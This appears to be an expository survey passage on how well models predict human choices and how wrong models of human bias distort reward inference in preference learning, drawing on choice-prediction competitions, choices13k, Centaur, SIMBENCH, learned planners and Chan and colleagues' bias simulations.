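People may also adjust their ratings as a learner's behaviour changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2017 finding that trainers judge behaviour relative to the learner's current ability. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for getting within two metres of a door on the first day and scold it for stopping there a week later. A learner that treats both ratings as measures of the same reward would average them and estimate that stopping there is neither good nor bad.

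*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people reward effort early in training and expect results later. In tasks that needed longer exploration, its evaluators gave inconsistent scores to similar behaviour. Rising standards would explain this, but so would carelessness or distraction. A better test would be to check whether scores for the same behaviour fell over time.

To adapt well, a teacher also has to know what the learner currently believes. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studies what happens when the teacher's understanding of those beliefs goes out of date, which is especially likely when several people take turns teaching. The learner shows the teacher two demonstrations in the order it thinks the teacher would rank them. In a simulation with four alternating teachers, outdated understanding reduced the benefit of letting teachers choose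 the examples. The learner recovered more of that benefit by picking pairs that corrected the teacher's misunderstanding than pairs that summarised its own beliefs.

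## How well can any model predict human choices?

Models of planning, belief, risk and teaching each account for some choices that the Boltzmann formula gets wrong. To measure how much a model still misses, researchers fit it to one set of choices and calculate its error on a separate, held-out set. They use held-out choices because a model with enough free parameters can match almost any data used to fit it.

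### How good could a prediction be?

Even a perfect model has some held-out error. Suppose 60% of a population would take a certain gamble, and an experimenter offers it to 16 people chosen at random from that population. The share who take it varies around 60% with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 16 = 0.015, so a model that correctly predicts 60% will typically miss by about 12 percentage points. This limit on accuracy is called the noise ceiling.

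Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use the limit to score theories. If $E$ is the held-out error, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

The naive error comes from a simple guess, and the best error comes from a lookup table that predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. The lookup table works only if many people have answered each question.

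They applied the measure to 179 Swiss students, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries.

| Prediction | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory does very well here, but the comparison is unfair to expected utility. The paper's expected utility rule predicts the utility of the lottery, without converting it back into money. In the earlier square-root example, where an even chance of 100 or nothing was as good as a sure 25, this rule would predict 5 rather than 25. The fit therefore pushes the utility curve towards a straight line (the fitted exponent was 0.98), so the rule's predictions are close to the average payoff. Prospect theory's value curve has the same problem, but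 its probability weights can still improve the predictions.

Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that every lottery had only two outcomes, and that prospect theory may have scored well because it is flexible enough to imitate a lookup table. Completeness also depends on which questions people are asked. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another set, where one move was clearly better against a random opponent.

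The last row of the table is the most important for a preference learner. The lookup table still has 63% of the naive error, largely because different students gave different answers about the same lottery. Completeness counts those differences as unpredictable, but they include the differences in values that a preference learner is supposed to find.

### The choice prediction competitions

Prospect theory looks much less complete on more varied problems. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition with 270 problems, each a choice between two lotteries. In some problems the probabilities were not shown. People chose repeatedly, with feedback starting after the first few choices. The organisers published 210 problems for training and kept the other 60 secret until the entries had been submitted.

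One of their baselines was BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". Suppose someone can have 16 for sure, or a gamble that pays 50 with a probability of 20%, 48 or 44 with a probability of 10% each, and otherwise 1. BEAST starts from the average payoffs, which favour the gamble by 3.8. It then adds the results of a few imagined outcomes, which can be biased in four ways:

- Expecting the worst favours the sure 16, because the gamble could pay only 1.
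- Treating all four outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble, which would then average about 36.
- Looking only at whether a payoff is a gain or a loss makes the options equal.
- Avoiding regret favours the sure 16, which turns out better 60% of the time.

Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with prospect theory on the problems most like those prospect theory was designed for, where probabilities are known and people have not yet received feedback. BEAST's squared error was 0.0100 and prospect theory's was 0.0198. BEAST had extra training data from the other kinds of problem, but the gap is still large for a theory that was 95% complete on the Swiss lotteries.

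The noise assumption made an even bigger difference. A version of prospect theory without randomness predicts that everyone will make the same choice. Its error was 0.1406, about seven times that of the version with randomness, so modeling biases correctly is of little use without also modeling noise.

### Why plain machine learning lost

A general-purpose learning algorithm could in principle discover all these biases. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports results on data from an earlier competition, held in 2015. The last column gives the square root of the error, which shows roughly how far off the predicted share of choices was.

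| Model | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, given only the gambles | 0.0739 | 27 points |
| Best plain machine learning method | 0.0552 | 23 points |
| Neural network, given features from BEAST | 0.0181 | 13 points |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Neural network, first trained to imitate BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 points |

The plain methods failed because they had fewer than a hundred problems to learn from. Each problem consists of a dozen numbers, and a network with no prior knowledge has to learn even that a payoff matters more when it is more likely, which is built into BEAST.

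The last row is Bourgin and colleagues' own method, which they call a cognitive model prior. They generated about 100,000 new problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each, and trained a network on those predictions. They then trained it a little further on the human data, in steps small enough that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

Models that included psychology also did better in the 2018 competition. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winning entry, by a team that included Bourgin and Peterson, gave a machine learning algorithm both BEAST's predictions and separate features for the tendencies behind them. The algorithm performed worse when either the predictions or the features were removed.

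Plonsky and colleagues measure the accuracy of the competition's winning model by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. That number was about 24 for the winner and about 23 for the runner-up, which used no machine learning. With only 60 test problems, 14 entries were statistically indistinguishable from the winner, so the competition is better evidence for using psychology than for combining it with machine learning.

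### Thirteen thousand gambles

Bourgin and colleagues then collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, with about 16 people per problem. Later papers give different counts. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) divide it into 13,102 training problems and 1,462 test problems in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. Their total of 14,564 probably counts some problems more than once, since they mention repeated measurements of the same problem.

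With this much data, the advantage of theory disappears. When Bourgin and colleagues trained on 1% of the training set, about 100 problems, a network with no earlier training had an error of 0.039, and one that had first been trained to imitate BEAST had an error of 0.016. On the full training set, the errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945. Someone building a preference learner is usually closer to the 100-problem case, because few people will answer thousands of questions about what they want.

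In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used the large dataset to compare theories. They wrote the theories as neural networks so that they could learn the shape of each curve from the data. Their models range from expected value, which has no curves to learn, through expected utility and prospect theory, to networks in which the value of one gamble can depend on the other.

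This tests prospect theory more fairly, because a bad result can't be blamed on the particular formulas that Tversky and Kahneman chose. Zhu and colleagues quote two of the errors, and the table lists them alongside results from Bourgin and colleagues.

| Model, tested on choices13k | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0402 | 20 points |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 0.0204 | 14 points |
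| Random forest (a standard machine learning method) | 0.0141 | 12 points |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0113 | 11 points |
| Best unrestricted network | 0.0091 | 10 points |

The mixture of theories combines several versions of the curves and weights them differently depending on the gambles on offer. It cuts prospect theory's error by almost half and is still recognisable as a theory of choice. The two papers didn't use identical test problems, so the small gap between the last two rows is weak evidence that either model is better.

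It is unclear how much further the error could fall, because people made each choice several times in a row and the sampling noise depends on how independent those repeats were. If 60% of people favour a gamble and each of 16 people always repeats their first choice, the sampling noise is 0.015, as before. If they choose independently each time, five choices per person reduce it to 0.003. The lowest error so far lies between these values, so it could be mostly noise or mostly things the model is missing.

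### Language models as predictors of people

All these models need the choice to be described in numbers. A language model can read the same instructions as the participants, so it can at least attempt any experiment that can be described in words.

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). During training, only the words that recorded people's responses counted towards the error, so the model learned to predict behaviour rather than the experiments' instructions.

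Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted better than they did when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine to a task with two.

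Critics mostly object to what Binz and colleagues conclude from this. *Not Even Wrong*, a 2025 commentary, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the published paper softened an earlier claim to have found a unified model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental processes. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes that such models are general at all.

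Another criticism concerns Centaur's predictions themselves. In the main test, Centaur was given each person's earlier responses, which made prediction easier because people often repeat themselves. Generating a whole session without those responses is harder. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and got human-like results, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which tested both prediction and generation, concludes that Centaur can't yet replace human participants.

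Researchers are already using Centaur to simulate participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026), AI agents designed experiments and proposed theories, and Centaur supplied 25 artificial participants for each experiment. The paper reports that theories found this way can generalise to people, based on ten human experiments that were not used in the search. This check is sensible because a theory fitted to artificial participants might describe only Centaur.

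### Predicting a crowd from a description

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict how a group will answer a question without seeing any of the group's earlier answers. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices13k. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. If people split 80–20, a prediction of 70–30 scores 67.

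Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, at 40.8. The leading models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better. Models did best on opinion surveys and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. Letting them reason for longer didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant improved its predictions by up to 40 points when people mostly agreed, but made them worse when people were most divided. Hu and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model favor a single best answer. That is a problem for a model of human noise, which also has to predict the spread of answers.

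Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model. The low score counts less against Centaur because most of these questions are nothing like its training experiments and it had no earlier responses to go on. Still, the result suggests that success on 160 laboratory tasks doesn't make a model good at predicting people in general.

Language models also tend to overestimate how rational people are. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu, Geng and colleagues, *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that extra reasoning didn't help because people often use quick rules of thumb.

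A preference learner that uses an untrained language model to model humans could mistake a person's caution about a bet for a lack of interest in the prize.

### Three predictors, one explanation

Further training on human choices reduces this problem. Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model on choices13k using three methods. Two of the methods, one of them copied from Centaur, trained the model to output the percentage of people who chose each gamble. The third used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before each prediction and received a higher reward the closer the prediction was to the true percentage.

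The three models had errors of 0.0144, 0.0155 and 0.0148, with no significant differences. Only the third also produced explanations of the choices, most often that people compare average payoffs and avoid risk.

Those reasons partly reflect the data and partly the model's prior assumptions, so they may not explain why people chose as they did. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the human choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the higher average. The model's reasoning shifted towards calculating averages, as it should, but it still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which this agent doesn't have. The researchers suggest that the prompt, which still referred to human choices, was partly responsible.

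### What accuracy leaves out

Centaur and the networks trained on choices13k predict choices from a description of the task. They don't take a candidate reward function as input, so a preference learner can't use them directly as its human model. A designer could describe a person's tastes to a language model and ask what that person would choose. But Hu and colleagues found that predictions got worse when they asked about specific groups, by 1 point on average for groups defined by gender and by 10 for groups defined by religious practice.

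Models can predict choices equally well and still contain different reward functions. Suppose someone treats a 50% chance of any cash prize as worth 35% of that prize for sure. One model explains this with a utility curve, $x^{0.66}$, on which each additional dollar adds less utility. Another assumes that the person values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 50% chance as if it were 35%. Both models predict the same choice between any 50% bet and any sure amount.

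Suppose an assistant has to choose for this person between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100. Under the first model, it should take the 40. Under the second, if the person is misjudging the odds, it should take the bet, which is worth 50 to them. Even perfect predictions on 50% bets can't show which model is right. Bets with other probabilities could, because under the first model a 10% chance of 100 is worth only 3, whereas people who distort probabilities usually overvalue small chances of winning. But the designer would still have to decide whether the distortion is a mistake or a preference.

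Accuracy on gambles may also not carry over to the judgments used to train chatbots. Marantz and Plonsky show that a small change in the task can change which model predicts best. They had a language model describe 1,000 pairs of lotteries in words, without numbers, and about 31 people chose between the lotteries in each pair.

| Model | Squared error on worded lotteries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on worded and numerical choices | 0.0110 |
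| GPT-4o, trained on worded choices | 0.0121 |
| Language model playing the participant, with its answers rescaled to fit human choices | 0.0170 |
| Features based on BEAST, extracted by a language model | 0.0395 |

Sampling noise could account for up to about 0.008 of each error, so the best model performed well. Features based on BEAST performed worst. On lotteries described with numbers, the order reversed, and a model that combined BEAST with machine learning beat GPT-4o by 0.0094 to 0.0104.

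BEAST's poor result may be partly due to the extraction, because a language model had to guess from a vague description which lottery had, for example, the better worst case. But a person reading the description also has to guess, and BEAST doesn't model how people do this. Comparing two chatbot answers involves much more of this guesswork. The labeller has to decide what the user wanted to know, whether a confident claim is true, and how much of the answer to read, and no dataset of gambles can show how people make these decisions.

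## Can human biases be learned instead of assumed?

A neural network could act as the planner instead of predicting choices from a description of the task. It would take a reward function as input and output a policy. Designers would then no longer have to guess which biases people have.

### What the learner needs to know first

Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so the learner needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues start by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. If someone is short-sighted in every maze, the learner can combine evidence from many mazes with different rewards to work out how short-sighted they are.

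This doesn't rule out a person who always picks what she hates, because she also plans the same way every time. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

Some rewards are easy to identify because people agree on them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger that estimated people's driving skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad.

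The assumption of a shared planner is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption because people may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. For example, someone who is good at planning a drive across town may be bad at planning a kitchen renovation.

### A planner with adjustable parts

The standard way to plan in a grid is value iteration, which gives every square a value and updates it repeatedly:

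$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities. Each round spreads information about rewards to neighbouring squares. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network that repeats roughly this calculation ten times with adjustable weights in place of $T$. If the weights imply that every step goes where the person intends, the network plans like an overconfident person, who walks right beside a penalty without expecting to slip.

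The learner can adjust either the weights or the rewards in small steps that make the observed actions more probable. If it holds the rewards fixed, it learns the planner, and if it holds the planner fixed, it infers the rewards. Shah and colleagues combine these steps in two ways:

- Algorithm 1 uses 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn the planner. It then uses that planner to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
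- Algorithm 2 has 8,000 demonstrations and no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal agent. It then infers rewards for the 8,000 real tasks, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Each demonstration is a complete policy for a random 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carry a reward or a penalty. The simulated people were of six types: optimal, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic, overconfident, and underconfident. The underconfident ones took long detours around penalties. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making 12 in all.

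For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational people and used it to infer everyone's rewards. They also tried an exact planner that assumes people are optimal. Each method's score is the reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Planner used to infer rewards | People without noise | People with noise | Average |
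|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near optimal) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact, assumes optimal | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the advantage came from handling noise. When people acted without noise, both algorithms did about as well as the network that assumed they were optimal. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where Algorithm 1 scored over 98% and neither fixed assumption reached 78%.

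Algorithm 2 needs to start with a near-optimal planner. Otherwise, the planner and the rewards can together predict the right moves even if the network doesn't assign high rewards to the squares people like. Adjusting the planner and the rewards in turn, rather than together, did even worse, at −3.9%.

The version without that start also predicted behaviour best. For optimal people, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, while its inferred rewards earned only 2.6%. The exact planner predicted just 25.7% of moves, barely better than guessing among five actions, but its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the inferred rewards here, partly because many squares have several equally good moves.

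### Is an exact planner better?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network as the planner. They base this on optimal people, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. Algorithm 2 scored 88.5%. (The paper's text says 86.2%, but its table gives that figure for the alternating version.)

That is a loss of about 11 points, roughly equal to the benefit of learning over the Boltzmann assumption (about 10 points) and about half the benefit over the assumption of optimality (about 22 points).

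The conclusion holds better for people who are biased but not noisy. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for them and beat both algorithms every time, even though its assumptions about how they plan were wrong in every case. But it scored only 8.7% for people with Boltzmann noise and no other bias, and its overall average was lower than that of the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

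The published results don't include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which would be a fairer competitor. That planner would probably do much better with noisy people, and might justify the original conclusion after all.

The test also penalizes systematic bias only lightly. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can score well just by finding the most rewarding square, since the best plan is usually to go there and stay. It could therefore misjudge the other six squares with little effect on its score. Such errors would matter more for an assistant that has to trade off several things a person cares about.

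### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer and colleagues remove the planner altogether. Their method trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and the network learns to predict the reward of each state directly from the behaviour. They prove that, under some technical conditions, its predictions approach

$$\hat r(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s) \mid \text{behaviour}\big]$$

as the training data grows. The best policy for this average reward function is also the best one available given what the behaviour reveals.

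A rerun of the gridworld test used 5,000 training examples and another 2,000 for choosing the best version of the network. For every type of simulated person, the direct method came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1. This supports the view that the approximate planner limited Algorithm 1's performance. It also suggests that a learner with thousands of known rewards doesn't need a better planner.

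The method can work even when the demonstrations don't show the task being done. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means the object is at the target and 0 means it is no closer than at the start. Training on the true rewards gave 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored about zero.

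In a simpler reaching task, the demonstrator drew a circle around the mirror image of the target. The robot scored 0.93 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, but only 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, it sometimes found places where the inferred reward was wrongly high.

A direct method's estimates also depend on the mix of rewards in its training data. Suppose a short-sighted person always stops at a small nearby reward, even when there is a reward of 10 farther away. If half the training tasks have the distant reward, the learner will estimate its value at 5. It will still estimate 5 in a new setting where only 10% of tasks have the distant reward, although the right estimate there is 1. A learner with a separate model of the planner could infer that the person's stop gives no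 evidence about the distant reward, and base its estimate on the 10% rate.

### Learning to read many kinds of people

Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners, so that a learner needs little data about each new person. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) does something similar for simulated agents, training a network called ToMnet on many agents with different goals and habits. The network's weights capture what the agents have in common, and a short list of numbers captures how each one differs. ToMnet can infer a new agent's goal from a few observations, and it learned to account for agents' false beliefs.

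Ho and Griffiths doubt that a general-purpose network is enough. They cite later work suggesting that standard networks have trouble representing false beliefs explicitly, and argue that a learner probably needs some built-in structure about rational action. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses related techniques to learn which reward functions are likely. This helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't teach the learner about biases.

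Habits can be informative even when they don't make an agent less efficient. In a test from *GRAIL* (2026), a simulated agent has two possible goals and several equally short routes. It goes north first when heading for one goal and east first when heading for the other. A method that only checks whether each step is efficient can't use this difference, but one that has learned the agent's habits can infer the goal early on.

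### Calibration with real people

When the goal is known, a bias can be learned from practice tasks, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine did with people's beliefs about a game's controls. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) applies the idea to people correcting a robot's steering. In calibration tasks, 34 people gave corrections while a path-finding algorithm computed the best route from each point. A network then learned a numerical profile of how each person's corrections differed from the right ones. For example, if someone always steers too late, the robot can shift their corrections earlier. This recovers the action the person should have taken, rather than their values.

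*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes learning how a person's β varies between situations, then using it to infer new goals from the start of a path. It describes a gridworld test with 20 people, but the human data did not yet exist.

In the most ambitious test, *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint, but the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions, out of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities.

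The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. They used these recordings to train and test several human models. The table shows four of these models, with their prediction errors for people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal, close to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
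| Optimal planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models based only on rewards predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. The imitation model predicted each action best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. A model combining the two was slightly less accurate but came much closer to people's real pace. Shah and colleagues had recommended this sort of middle ground, with some known structure and some learning from data.

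Laidlaw and colleagues then used the combined model in simulated sessions to train an assistant, which practised predicting the finished house from the builder's actions. Real people needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

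This is good evidence that a learner can infer goals from real behaviour using a human model learned from only a few people. It is weaker evidence that the human model explains the difference between the two AI assistants, because their training also differed. The researchers compared assistants trained with different human models only in simulation, where the combined models seemed to produce the best assistants.

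### Could a foundation model be the planner?

The term "behaviour foundation model" has two meanings. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), it means a network that has learned near-optimal policies for a large family of reward functions. Such a network takes the input a planner needs but contains no human biases.

The other kind of model learns from human data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes several besides Centaur, including Be.FM, which draws on the behavioural science literature, and Socrates, which uses large social surveys. These models may capture human biases, but nobody seems to have used one as the likelihood in reward inference yet.

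*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes each candidate goal in words and uses the probability a language model gives to each action under a particular goal and belief. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that someone who wants milk will open the fridge, and a 5% chance that someone who wants a book will. Seeing a person open the fridge then multiplies the odds that they want milk rather than a book by six. If the language model's probabilities overstate how rational people are, though, that error will carry over into the inferred goals.

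A model trained on human choices could reduce that problem, but it would have to work in unfamiliar situations. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested one such model, Centaur, on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data, in which people have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

The closest use in RLHF is the language-model judge from *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, but it only estimates whether a bias was present and doesn't predict what someone with particular values would choose.

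### What the tests can check

| Source | Whose behaviour | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated people | True rewards |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Simulated demonstrators | True rewards |
| *Machine Theory of Mind* | Simulated agents | True goals |
| *GRAIL* | Simulated agents | True goals |
| *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* | Real people | Correct steering for a known goal |
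| Laidlaw and colleagues | Real people | Assigned blueprints |
| *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | Simulated labellers | Correct answers |

Researchers know the ground truth because they chose the goal or the question. As with calibrating β, a designer has to assume that what the learner found on assigned tasks also applies to people's own choices. The gridworld, robot arm and Minecraft experiments don't test this assumption, because each trained and tested the learner on the same kind of task.

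Researchers could test whether a planner learned from one task applies to another, without needing to know anyone's private values. They could learn a person's planner from mazes, then use it to infer the goals that person was assigned in a budgeting game. If the planner didn't help there, it would be hard to justify using it to infer what the same person wants from a career.

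## How much does a wrong human model distort the inferred values?

Any human model a learner uses will be wrong to some degree, whether a designer wrote it by hand or a network learned it from mazes. This would be acceptable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred values.

Measuring the distortion requires knowing the person's true reward function. Nobody knows this for real people, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and proofs. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases and compared what a learner could infer using the right human model with what it could infer using the wrong one.

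### Biases as edits to one equation

Value iteration, the planning method that Shah and colleagues' network imitates, finds values that satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| max | Noise | Replace the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average |
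| $P$ | Illusion of control | Raise every probability to the power $n$, then rescale |
| $P$ | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply every probability by $e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$, then rescale |
| $r$ | Loss aversion | Shrink large rewards and multiply losses by $c$ |
| $r + \gamma V$ | Caring only about the most intense moment | Replace the sum with a maximum |
| $\gamma$ | Myopia | Lower γ, plan only $h$ steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically |

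For example, someone with an illusion of control of $n = 2$ treats an 80% chance of success as 94%.

Chan and colleagues' main test used 20 small random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or the human model, not from approximation. The researchers scored the learner by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function. Lower is better, and a learner that gives all 64 candidates the same probability scores ln 64, or 4.16.

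### Worse than no inference

When the learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its log loss was often so high that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly.

Evidence can make a learner's estimates worse when its human model is wrong. Suppose someone stops at a sandwich shop worth 1 to them. A restaurant farther on is worth either 10 or 0 to them, with equal probability, but they never look that far ahead, so they stop for a sandwich in both cases. A learner that models this correctly stays at 50–50, for a log loss of 0.69. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 assumes that someone who valued the restaurant at 10 would almost never stop for a sandwich, so it gives that value a probability of about 0.0002. Its log loss is close to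 0 if the restaurant is worth 0 and 8.7 if it is worth 10, which averages 4.3.

The Boltzmann learner would also make worse recommendations. It would always pick the sandwich, worth 1, whereas a learner that kept its prior would pick the restaurant, worth 5 on average.

Shah and colleagues found much less damage when their exact planner wrongly assumed that biased people were optimal, as long as those people weren't noisy. Part of the difference comes from scoring with log loss. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good inferences, and a β of 10 makes the learner very confident. Log loss also penalises a learner for believing in the wrong reward function even if that function leads to the same plan as the true one. So Chan and colleagues' result shows that the learner's beliefs can be worse than useless, but its recommendations may still be decent.

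In RLHF, training on biased feedback can also be worse than no training. In the experiment with a fixed β and mostly biased labels, the language model became far less accurate than it was before training. The researchers chose how many of those labels would be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how large the drop usually is.

### A roughly right model

A learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The type didn't always have to be exact either. A learner that assumed a low discount factor still beat the Boltzmann learner when the simulated people instead planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the same was true with the two biases swapped.

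The sandwich example suggests why. A learner that assumes the person looks three minutes ahead, when they look only two, still correctly infers that they didn't consider a restaurant ten minutes away. It misjudges only the places between two and three minutes away.

This is encouraging for designers, who may know that people are short-sighted but not how short-sighted they are. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several, and a learner that assumes the right type of bias in one case may still assume the wrong type for the others.

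### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested except loss aversion had at least one setting that made people more informative than perfect rationality did, provided that the learner modelled the bias exactly. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

In their driving simulation, for example, a driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, without losing speed. The learner doesn't know which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed overtakes the front car by going off the road.

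| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true preferences | Driving score using inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely values, a learner that finds out nothing has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver who plans seven steps ahead reveals almost nothing. The other two figures could be explained by which drivers leave the road instead of merging. If drivers with two of the four values leave, the learner can narrow four possibilities down to two, for a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only the driver who cares most about speed leaves, the average log loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.824.

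The last two columns come from a different inference method, which searches for a single best set of preferences. A similarity of 1 means the inferred preferences have the right proportions, and a driving score of 1 is the best possible. The search started from the true preferences, so these results are probably better than they would be from another starting point. The inferred preferences were closer to the truth at three steps than at five, but they led to slightly worse driving.

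Noise can be informative too, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes less often when they would lose more reward. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner can identify a reward function from such behaviour even when it could infer nothing about that function from perfectly rational behaviour. In their example, one action is worth some positive number θ and another is worth 0, so a perfectly rational person takes the first action whatever the size of θ. Their proof assumes the learner knows the exact probability of each action, but a real learner would have to estimate it. To tell a θ of 9 from a θ of 10 when β is 1, it would have to distinguish a mistake rate of about 1 in 8,000 from one of about 1 in 22,000.

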